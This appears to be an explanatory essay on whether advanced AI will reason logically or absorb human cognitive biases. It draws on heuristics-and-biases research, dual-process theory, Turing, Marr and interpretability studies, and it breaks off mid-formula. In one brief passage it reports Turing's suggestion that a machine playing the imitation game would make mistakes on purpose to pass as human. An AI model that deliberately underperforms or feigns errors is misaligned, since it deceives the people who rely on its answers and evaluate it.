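# Whether advanced AI will be logical and rational or inherit the associative biases of human thinking

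## The belief that a thinking machine must be logical, and the argument against it

Because computers calculate without slips, many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to reason logically and without prejudice. The cold, literal-minded robot of films and novels is a familiar example. The argument against this expectation is that current AI systems learn associations from human writing, and may pick up human irrationality along with them.

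*Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, uses "mechanomorphism" for the assumption that AIs must share the stereotyped limits of machines, such as rigidity and coldness, because they are made of mechanical parts. The belief that a thinking machine must be flawlessly logical is a flattering version of the same stereotype.

People expect machines to be logical more in some tasks than in others. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, reports that under some conditions people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, a pattern that Logg and colleagues named "algorithm appreciation" in 2019. This happens particularly in analytical and predictive work, where people see machines as more objective or consistent. They accept AI less readily in healthcare, criminal justice and moral evaluation. Even in medicine, Vicente and colleagues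 found that participants viewed AI decision aids as "objective, secure and impartial" when the aids reproduced biases from their training data. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which summarises that work, attributes this impression partly to chatbots' encyclopaedic tone, their frequent references to "research", and their lack of any apparent race, gender or class.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports an experiment in which people played a guessing game against language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Each player names a number, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. A player who assumes that everyone else is reasoning carefully will keep lowering their guess until it reaches zero, the game's equilibrium. Of the people who chose zero against the models, most explained that they expected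 the models to reason through to the equilibrium, while 36% expected the models to cooperate, although cooperation benefits nobody in this game. Only six people appealed to reasoning and four to cooperation, so the result is evidence that some people expect machines to reason logically, but weak evidence of how common that expectation is.

People may believe that a thinking machine must be logical partly because many of them, according to *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), treat "thinking" as a synonym for logical reasoning. In that study, readers' scores followed their opinion of AI more than the writing itself. Those who believed that AI can think tended to overrate its reasoning, and sceptics tended to overrate the reasoning in texts by humans.

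### The argument in three steps

The argument against the belief circulates in many versions. Set out as premises, it runs as follows.

1. How well a system reasons depends on its algorithm, the procedure that turns inputs into outputs, and not on the machine that runs the algorithm.
2. On open-ended problems, where nobody can list the relevant facts and rules in advance, learned association may work better than deterministic logic. Developers who want capable systems therefore have a reason to build systems that learn associations.
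3. A system that learns associations from skewed human data may take over irrational associations along with sound ones.

Conclusion: an advanced AI may be irrational in much the way that people are, although it runs on a computer.

That conclusion contains two claims that need different support. The claim that an AI *need not be logical* is about what is possible, and the premise about algorithms is almost enough to support it. One program that runs perfectly but reasons badly is enough, as Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, pointed out long before language models existed. The premise about open-ended problems makes it more likely that such an AI will exist, because it gives developers a motive to build one.

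The forecast that an AI *will be biased as humans are* depends on several conditions. The skewed associations must be in the data, training must pick them up, later training must leave them in place, and the system must use them roughly as a person would. If any of these conditions fails, the system could still be far from logical, with errors that no human makes. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* warns that an AI can be very good at imitating humans without being human-like. That warning is about wants and emotions, and it applies only partly to biases, because a model that imitates a biased judgement has produced a biased judgement, whatever goes on inside it. But the imitation doesn't show whether the bias will also appear in situations unlike those in the training text.

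A biased answer does not prove that the reasoning behind it was illogical. A program that deduces flawlessly from the false premise that every shy, tidy person is a librarian will misclassify the many farmers who are shy and tidy.

Popular writing often reaches the same conclusion for different reasons. Gilburt (2018), in the blog essay *Irrational AI*, defined rational decisions as logical decisions based on data, and argued that humans and machines both fall short of them for "strikingly similar reasons". His reasons are practical: no dataset is complete, accurate and unbiased, the computing power to process one would be expensive, and businesses under competitive pressure cut corners. His argument does not rely on neural networks. He accepted that an automated system will follow the right algorithms every time once people find them, which implies that better data and bigger budgets would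 make machines more rational. The three-step argument gives less reason to expect this, because it attributes the problem to how the system learns. Gilburt also considered giving an AI human values a step towards bias, but this confuses what an agent wants with how well it reasons, which the exact standards of rationality treat separately.

### Written rules and trained weights

The belief that a thinking machine must be logical fairly described an older kind of AI, the expert system, which stores specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, had several hundred such rules. One was roughly that if the infection is in the blood, the sample comes from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence that the organism is *Bacteroides*.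 The program started from a possible diagnosis, searched for rules that would establish it, and then looked for the facts those rules required, asking the doctor when necessary.

MYCIN used rule-based inference, with explicit steps that applied to any patient whose details met the rules' conditions. A specialist could read a faulty rule and correct it. The rules could still contain human errors, because people wrote them. MYCIN also attached numerical degrees of certainty to its conclusions, because medical evidence seldom permits strict deduction.

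A neural network, by contrast, is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A modern system has billions of them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, and a language model's training usually proceeds in phases.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then looks up the token that came next and computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a huge body of text. The network learns to give "pepper" a high probability after "salt and",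 though the code contains no rule about condiments. The loss also doesn't measure whether the text is true or its reasoning valid, so predicting the writers' common mistakes lowers it just as predicting their sound reasoning does.

*Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model that predicts their ratings, or an automatic check that a mathematical answer is correct. A human rater can reward a persuasive fallacy, whereas an automatic check rewards only the correct answer.

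Developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to make *reasoning models*, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model produces these steps token by token through its weights, like any other text, even when they look like a chain of logical rules.

"Deterministic logic" is a slightly misleading name for the alternative to learned association, because a network with fixed weights is also close to deterministic. The same text gives the same probabilities, and chance enters mainly when the program draws a token from them. The more important difference is that logic follows steps someone has stated explicitly, while a network relies on associations it learned in training, which are stored in its weights.

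### Heuristics and biases in human judgement

The comparison with human irrationality draws on research that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began around 1970. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people rely on a few heuristics, which reduce hard questions about probability to simpler operations. Their abstract lists three: people judge how probable it is that something belongs to a class by how much it resembles the class (representativeness), judge how frequent something is by the instances that come to mind (availability), and estimate quantities by adjusting from a number they already have (anchoring). These heuristics take little effort and usually work, but they also produce "systematic and predictable errors".

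In one experiment, people's probability estimates strayed far from the exact standard set by Bayes' rule. Subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that it contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Under Bayes' rule, the correct odds are the prior odds multiplied by the weight of the evidence. Both groups of subjects read the same sketches, so the weight of the evidence cancels out, and the first group's odds should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times the second group's. Instead, the two groups gave essentially the same answers. For a man called Dick, whose description contained nothing relevant to either profession, both groups put the probability at 0.5.

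The subjects knew the rule. When asked about an unknown person without a sketch, they correctly answered 0.7 or 0.3. But even a worthless description led them to compare the person with stereotypes instead of applying the rule.

People neglect sample size in a similar way. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Of the students, 53 said the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the hospitals. If boys and girls are equally likely, the small hospital should record roughly 55 such days and the large one about 25. Even experienced research psychologists, who were trained in statistics, put too much faith in small samples.

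The closest parallel to machine learning in the paper is a story about flight instructors. They had noticed that trainees they praised for an exceptionally smooth landing usually did worse next time, while those they criticised for a rough landing usually did better. They concluded that praise harms and criticism helps. But an extreme performance tends to precede a more ordinary one regardless of feedback. The instructors had learned a false link from accurate observations, which shows that a learner can pick up bad associations even when its data are not skewed.

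### Association, rules and the dispute over two systems

*The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* (Sloman, 1996) proposes that the mind has an associative system, which works through similarity and through what tends to occur together in time, and a rule-based system, which works on symbols with logical content and variables. When a shopper works out change, the answer may come to mind by association, or the shopper may have to calculate it using rules. Sloman holds that the two systems can produce different answers to the same problem at the same time, and that the rule-based system can suppress the associative one, but not completely. This would explain why someone who knows a rule may still answer by resemblance.

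Association in this sense is not inherently irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* refers to its "arationality": a creature's causal history links two ideas, so that one brings the other to mind. Whether the link misleads depends on that history and on the case at hand.

Sloman wrote that brains probably work as networks of associations, while computers process symbols step by step. Psychologists had long modelled the mind on the digital computer, although, as the textbook chapter *Questioning Foundations* recounts, alternatives existed from the start. Connectionists modelled thought as many simple processors exchanging signals in parallel. Language models descend from that tradition. Although they run on digital computers, the way they learn places them in the category Sloman assigned to brains.

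Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made a version of the distinction famous, calling the two kinds of thinking System 1 (fast, intuitive) and System 2 (slow, deliberate), as Research Live's *New frontiers* notes. Psychologists still dispute the distinction. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend dual-process theory, but quote critics who find it vague, badly supported or unnecessary. These critics include Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, who argue that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules.

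Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, disputed the distinction between the associative and rule-based systems. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines many weak constraints at once, which should make it associative, yet it explicitly follows the rules of probability. They also disputed Sloman's evidence, including a well-known problem in which people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Between 80 and 90% judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts, so the usual conclusion is that people judge by resemblance instead of logic. Gigerenzer and Regier replied that some 30 to 40% of participants seem to take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, and on that reading their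 choice breaks no rule. When a language model fails a puzzle of this kind, there will be the same doubt about whether it reasoned badly or interpreted the wording differently.

More recent criticism concerns the idea that sound answers need slow thought. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviewed experiments in which people answer once under time pressure, often while holding something else in memory, and then again with time to think. Those who end with the correct answer often gave it the first time. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, limits on deliberation cut accuracy on classic bias problems only from 62% to 52%. De Neys concedes that no experiment can guarantee that people did not deliberate at all. He also accepts that deliberation sometimes corrects an intuition, but claims that this happens less often than the standard picture implies.

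Deliberation may improve answers even without a switch from association to rules. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks, each with forecasts from four experts of stated accuracy. They told one group to decide quickly and intuitively and the other to take its time. The slower group came closer to the Bayesian solution but showed no shift towards step-by-step rules. A model in which activation spreads through a network until it settles on a coherent picture gave the best account of most participants in both groups. All the information was on the screen in a simple table, so a problem that demands a long proof might give a different result. Still, if a reasoning model gives better answers after more steps, that alone does not show that it has stopped associating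 and started to follow rules.

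## Why a computer that never miscalculates can still reason badly

If reasoning depends on the algorithm and not on the machine that runs it, a computer can carry out every operation correctly and still reason badly. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs inevitably be cold and logical* argues that an AI's thinking need not take on the qualities people associate with computers, just as human thinking runs on neurotransmitters without taking on the qualities of chemistry. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs “just math”?* describes the inference from correct operations to correct thinking as a fallacy of composition, the assumption that a whole must have the character of its parts. For example, ones and zeros can encode a picture of flowers in sunlight that does not look numerical.

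These comparisons make the inference doubtful, but they don't show where it goes wrong. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had already identified the mistake in 1950.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. One objection was that machines cannot make mistakes, so the interrogator could identify the machine by setting arithmetic problems and checking the accuracy of the answers. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. He also thought the objection confused two kinds of mistake.

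An *error of functioning* occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave in a way its designers did not intend. Philosophers usually ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that cannot break down. Turing accepted that abstract machines never make mistakes of this kind.

An *error of conclusion* can occur only when the machine's output has a meaning, for instance as an equation or an English sentence. A machine that types a false one has made such an error, even if every part worked. Turing's crudest example was a machine that only types "0 = 1". His more realistic example was a machine that generalizes from the cases it has observed. This method must sometimes give false results, because the next case may differ from past ones.

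Reliable hardware prevents errors of functioning but not errors of conclusion. A chip that executed every instruction perfectly would still output "0 = 1" if its program led it to. Real chips round long decimals and occasionally fail, so a computer that never miscalculates is an idealisation.

Turing also suggested that people underestimate machines because they have seen thousands of them, nearly all ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that. The belief that machine logic is flawless may likewise be an error of conclusion, drawn from experience with calculators and cash registers.

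### Poe's chess player

Edgar Allan Poe had inferred more than a century earlier that a machine's logic would be perfect. A showman named Maelzel was exhibiting the Turk, a figure that appeared to play chess by clockwork. Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, in 1835, according to Library of America (2018), and became convinced that it was a hoax. Smithsonian magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path* notes that most people already thought, correctly, that a human controlled it.

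In an 1836 essay, Poe argued that the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, was not a "pure machine", partly because it sometimes lost and a pure machine would always win. He reasoned that once an inventor had found the principle by which a machine can play chess, extending that principle would enable it to win a game, and extending it further would enable it to win every game. He expected a chess machine to be as infallible as a calculator, even though he saw that chess differs from arithmetic. Ellison (2017), in *Poe Exposes Maelzel’s Automated Chess Player, Part II*, quotes his remark that the chess player had "no analogy, whatever" with Charles Babbage's calculating machine.

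Later chess machines proved him wrong. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which chose its moves by searching vast numbers of continuations, lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who won three games to its one. The way it judged positions can explain the loss without any faulty circuit. If Anyone Builds It's *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* describes that method as fairly simple and quotes Kasparov on how he exploited its limits. He said he avoided giving the computer any concrete goal to calculate towards, and its play drifted.

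Minsky took up Poe's argument in *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He replied that most arguments that machines must be logical confuse how a machine works inside with how it will appear to behave. These arguments hold that machines work by rules, do only what they are told, and handle only quantities. A logical explanation of a machine's parts does not automatically supply a simple, logical explanation of what the whole machine does, though designers who build one on neat, logical principles are tempted to expect neat, logical behaviour from it.

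On this view, Poe overlooked that people can use "logical language to describe illogical reasoning". A programmer could write a precise procedure that treats every coincidence as a cause, and a computer would follow it exactly. Minsky doubted that even people often use logic to solve problems, rather than to test and tidy ideas they found in other ways.

### A faultless calculation about a penguin

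A single unit of the kind that neural networks contain in great numbers is enough to show how this happens. Suppose that the unit estimates whether an animal can fly from three facts, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its weights are +2 for feathers, +1 for wings and −0.5 for swimming, and it adds a constant of −1. A penguin has feathers and wings and can swim, so its score is

*z* = 2 + 1 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5

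The unit converts the score *z* into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a score of 1.5, the result is about 0.82, so the unit gives an 82% probability that a penguin can fly. This conclusion is false even though every calculation is correct, so a more precise computer would not fix it.

A mallard, which can fly, also has feathers and wings and can swim, so it gets the same 82%. No choice of weights could separate the two birds, because the unit receives identical inputs for both. Given only those three facts, 82% may be a sensible estimate, since most swimming birds can fly.

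The answer is harder to excuse if the unit has better information and doesn't use it. Suppose it gains a fourth input, "is a penguin", with a weight of 0. The output for a penguin is still 82%, although the decisive fact is now available. If training changes that weight to −6, the score falls to −4.5 and the probability to about 1%, with the same chip doing the same kind of arithmetic.

### Marr's three levels

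The neuroscientist David Marr provided a way to say where such errors lie. In his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that a full understanding of any information-processing machine requires descriptions at three levels:

- The *computational theory* states what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute.
- The level of *representation and algorithm* covers how the machine encodes its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
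- The *hardware implementation* is the physical device that carries out the steps.

Marr's example was a supermarket cash register, which adds prices because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Mathematicians can prove that these conditions define addition.

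The register may use the method taught in school, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm on entirely different hardware. Marr also mentioned a computer that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. It played noughts and crosses using a standard algorithm that cannot lose. A machine made of wooden sticks could therefore play perfectly, though at a far simpler game than the chess game Deep Blue lost.

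A cash register can fail at any of the three levels. A broken wire is a hardware fault, which Turing would have called an error of functioning. An addition program that doesn't carry digits has a bad algorithm. A register that correctly adds the full prices when the shop has promised a discount is doing the wrong computation. Better hardware would fix only the broken wire. In the penguin example, the missing input is a fault in the representation, and the zero weight is a fault in the learned procedure.

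Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, applied Marr's scheme to language models. At the computational level, training optimises these models to predict the next token, which suggests that they will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. An experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, supported this prediction. When the model had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17% if it was 29. Ku and colleagues suggest that this is because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. GPT-4 is out of date, so the figures do not describe current systems. But the experiment clearly shows an error from a level above the hardware, because the hardware could count to 29 as reliably as to 30.

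Marr's scheme also shows that the premise about algorithms is slightly too strong. He described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely", because hardware influences which algorithms are practical. A brain has about 10,000 times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates, so parallel methods suited brains and step-by-step methods suited the computers of Marr's day. Since then, engineers have made large neural networks practical with chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Hardware therefore affects how AI systems reason, but recently it has moved developers from explicit logic towards learned association.

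### Written and learned procedures

Ordinary programs are algorithms too, so the shorthand that an AI is "an algorithm, not a computer" does not identify what is special about AI. An essay in The New Atlantis explains an algorithm as a set of distinct, well-defined steps, such as sorting a bookshelf by finding the book that comes first in the alphabet, swapping it into first place, and repeating with the rest. Spreadsheets and calculators run algorithms of this kind and deserve their reputation for accuracy. The essay argues against the idea that the mind is a computer, but it accepts that a program is independent of the hardware that runs it.

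The more useful contrast is between a procedure somebody wrote, like the instructions for sorting books or MYCIN's rules, and one that training produced, like the one in a network's weights. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that these models learn their own strategies during training and that Anthropic's researchers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

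Turing expected this, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only rules of a "less pretentious kind", which hold for a time. In a neural network, the scheme for combining inputs and weights stays fixed, while training changes the weights. Turing added that learned processes never give completely certain results, because otherwise the machine could not unlearn them.

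The procedure a language model learns can differ greatly from the operations of the chip it runs on, even in arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four openly available language models complete sums such as "226 – 68 =". To find which components mattered, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity during a different sum and measured how far the answer shifted. The models relied on a small share of their neurons, each of which responded to a simple numerical pattern, rather than on memorised answers or a general method such as working column by column. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every number in that range. The models produced the correct answer, 158, because many neurons each slightly raised its probability.

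Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the models' performance. The models are small or old by current standards, and the sums involved numbers only up to about 1,000. Even so, the processor uses exact subtraction to run a procedure that subtracts by rough clues.

Some learned procedures are more definite. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized models and concluded that the models represent numbers on a helix and add two numbers by manipulating their helices. This is an algorithm, though not one taught in schools. But Nikankin and colleagues had argued that similar periodic patterns reported by other researchers were only part of a more complex mechanism, so it is not settled how tidy the learned arithmetic is.

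Written procedures need not be strictly logical. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) quotes Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, who claimed in 1995 that computers had been thinking both "logically" and "intuitively" for 35 years. Simon was referring to programs that simulate human thought with symbols, not to large networks trained on text.

### Fixed rules, exact networks and calculators

A neural network follows rules at every step, but those rules specify how to multiply and add weights, not what to conclude about birds. Turing distinguished *rules of conduct* from *laws of behaviour* in reply to the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can consciously act on, such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as the law that a man will squeak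 if you pinch him. People who judge by stereotype obey the laws of behaviour as strictly as logicians do, so obeying such laws is not enough to make a system logical.

The objection does point to a real advantage, since an engineer can record every operation behind a network's answer and nobody can do that with a brain. But the record may be hard to interpret. In an example from the essay in The New Atlantis, someone who follows a long list of instructions for comparing pairs of numbers may never discover that the task is to sort books. Studying only a program's answers can reveal just as little. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

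A better objection is that neural networks can implement logic exactly. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of +10 and a constant of −15. If both inputs are 1, the score is 5 and the output is over 99%. Otherwise, the score is −5 or lower and the output is under 1%. After rounding, this is the logical operation AND. A unit with one input, a weight of −10 and a constant of +5 computes NOT. Engineers can build any logical circuit from these two operations.

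Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, went further and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add whole numbers. They then verified its learned algorithm in full, including rare cases, and found no way for it to fail. This shows that neural networks are not illogical by nature, which is compatible with the premise about algorithms. Quirke and colleagues used a mathematically specified framework to achieve exact addition, whereas the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied had learned arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text and had not learned a robust method.

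Exact logic would not guarantee good reasoning, because a machine might draw only valid conclusions and still never reach a useful one. Turing considered giving a learning machine a complete system of logical inference from the start. He noted that the rules permit a very large number of steps at each stage, and that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one.

Digital systems can also hand exact work to other programs, such as a calculator or a theorem prover, which checks whether a conclusion follows from given premises. *Close enough?* (2026) describes language models as "notoriously unreliable at arithmetic" when they work alone, even though they have helped to solve open problems in mathematics. According to *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), their accuracy in multiplication depends strongly on the total number of digits times the number of nonzero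 digits. By that measure, 347 × 256 scores 36 and 300 × 200 only 12. A pocket calculator does both easily, and *Close enough?* notes that commercial models often use such tools for larger calculations.

Using a tool such as a calculator removes a whole class of mistakes, for models as well as people. But the model still has to recognise that it needs the tool and give it the right problem. If it gives a theorem prover the false premise that every animal with feathers and wings can fly, the prover will validly prove that a penguin can fly.

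### Neither a stereotypical machine nor a person

Because a computer can run a faulty algorithm without error, its accuracy does not show that an AI running on it will be logical. Nor does this show that AI will be illogical, since a chip that can run the faulty penguin unit can also run the corrected one, or a theorem prover. Predicting how an advanced AI will reason requires knowing which procedures developers will choose and what training will put into them.

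On the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn against assuming that an AI must resemble a person (anthropomorphism) or a simple machine (mechanomorphism). They reject even arguments of these kinds that support their own view that advanced AI may destroy humanity. For example, the claim that AIs will resent unpaid work and take revenge assumes without evidence that they have human emotions. Others argue that an AI will destroy humanity because it misunderstands an instruction. This assumes the AI is as obtuse as a runaway lawnmower, but a capable system could predict very well what its operators meant.

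The main example is Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him because he thought winning required intuition and imagination. In the first game of their 1996 match, Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found the move by search, without anything like his intuition, and it won their 1997 rematch. So neither a move nor a mistake that looks human proves that the machine thinks like a human.

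Yudkowsky and Soares expect future AIs to think in new and strange ways, unlike either people or stereotypical machines. Deep Blue shows this is possible, but it is weaker evidence about language models because its task was to find winning moves, not to predict human ones.

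## What counts as rational, and what counts as a bias

Any claim that an AI reasons badly, or as badly as a person, requires a standard of good reasoning. Researchers use at least four: whether conclusions follow from premises, whether degrees of belief are consistent with one another, whether beliefs match the world, and whether a reasoner makes good use of limited time and computing power. A system can meet one standard and fail another. People who expect a machine to be logical usually have deduction in mind, while psychologists who call human judgement biased have mostly measured it against probability theory.

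### Deductive validity

An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. If every penguin is a bird and this animal is not a bird, then it is not a penguin. Logicians call this form modus tollens, and it is valid for any content. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason tested whether people reason by such forms. *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, reports that the content of the sentences influenced most people's answers, which Wason considered irrational.

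Validity is too weak a standard because a valid argument can start from false premises, and too strict because it rules out reasonable inferences whose conclusions are not certain. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever is not arguing validly, since other illnesses also cause fevers. A reasoner that accepted only valid inferences could never learn a general lesson from experience, because the next case might always be different. Probability theory is the usual standard for conclusions that the evidence makes likely but not certain.

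### Coherent probabilities

An agent is coherent if its beliefs or preferences don't contradict one another. For degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, coherence usually means obeying the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no probability is below 0. A statement that logic alone makes true, such as "it will rain or it won't", has probability 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

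These axioms explain why the common answer to the Linda problem counts as a mistake. Let *A* be "Linda is a bank teller" and *B* be "Linda is a feminist". Every bank teller either is a feminist or is not, so

P(*A*) = P(*A* and *B*) + P(*A* and not *B*)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(*A* and *B*) cannot exceed P(*A*). Suppose that 5 out of 100 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and that 4 of those 5 are feminists. Then Linda has a 5% probability of being a bank teller and a 4% probability of being a feminist bank teller. A description that suggested feminism more strongly could at most make the two probabilities equal. As a simpler example, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew says that nobody should be more confident that a person is taller than six feet than that the person is taller than five feet.

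The mathematics is certain, but it does not show what a particular person got wrong. People who take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist are comparing P(*A* and *B*) with P(*A* and not *B*), and the axioms allow either to be larger. In the example, they are 4% and 1%. Arkes and colleagues also point out that Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder judged children's reasoning by the same rule and reported that most children follow it from about the age of eight. Adults who fail the Linda problem may therefore know the rule but not see that it applies.

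A well-known argument for obeying the axioms of probability concerns betting. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. She values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry at the same amount. She buys both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch Book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses credences of 0.51 in the same case, where the certain loss is only 2 cents, so credences can be more or less incoherent.

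A bookmaker can exploit the usual answer to the Linda problem in the same way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller but only a 10% chance that she is a bank teller. He will pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she is a feminist bank teller, and he will sell a ticket that pays $1 if she is a bank teller for 10 cents. He is now down 20 cents and can't win it back, because whenever he collects a dollar on the first ticket, he owes a dollar on the second.

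The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that anyone whose betting prices violate the probability axioms can be offered a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. A converse theorem shows that, with some restrictions on the bets, no such set exists for prices that obey the axioms.

The obvious objection is that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. A generous bookmaker could even reverse the bets and give her a certain gain. The trouble with incoherence therefore cannot simply be that it costs money. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. The woman with the two weather tickets values them at $1.20, although together they amount to a plain dollar. (A related argument, the money pump, applies to preferences that run in a circle.)

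### Correspondence with the world

*Inquiry under bounds*, on The Brains Blog, describes a "Standard Picture" in which rationality is only a matter of consistency or coherence. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond argued for giving equal weight to correspondence. *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) summarises the distinction: coherence criteria compare a judgement with logic or some other formal model, while correspondence criteria measure how accurately people predict or judge real events.

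Coherent beliefs can be far less accurate than incoherent ones, as Arkes and colleagues show. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent but wrong. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that the South African government's similar belief led to some 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS, and also gives a 1% chance that it doesn't, is incoherent because the probabilities add up to 100.9%, but that person would have started treatment.

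One common measure of inaccuracy squares the difference between each credence and the statement's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), then adds the results. The coherent denier scores 1.96 out of a possible 2, and the incoherent believer scores about 0.0001.

Coherence still has some connection with accuracy. The woman with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has an error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. If she changed both credences to 0.5, her error would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 either way. She can therefore get closer to the truth without learning anything about the weather. Coherence removes this avoidable error, which may be small, but coherent credences can still be far from the truth.

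Measuring accuracy requires many cases, because one good outcome may be luck. A man who spends his savings on lottery tickets and wins has not shown that he decides well. Language models add a further complication because pretraining rewards them for matching what people write, not for matching the world.

### The cost of thinking

Perfect coherence can take more computation than it is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person must risk money on a remote digit of π. Probability theory treats the digit as certain because it follows from the definition of π, so a person who complied fully with the theory would have to work it out. Savage saw that this would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize.

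In 1955, Herbert Simon proposed replacing the ideal of perfect rationality with one that suits the information and computing capacity people and animals actually have. He later called this bounded rationality. His best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. A person who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second without looking at the rest, because its payoffs all lie between $5.50 and $9.75.

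Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, contrast two short procedures for making a choice. The perfectly rational one evaluates every option and returns the best. The bounded one draws options at random, guided by prior knowledge, and stops at the first that is good enough. If one option in a hundred is good enough, a random search will need about a hundred draws whether there are ten thousand options or a million, while the perfectly rational procedure will take a hundred times as long with a million as with ten thousand.

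Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give bounded rationality a formula. Let *H* be the set of procedures that a particular brain can carry out. The value of a procedure *h* is

*V*(*h*) = E[*u*(result)] − E[cost]

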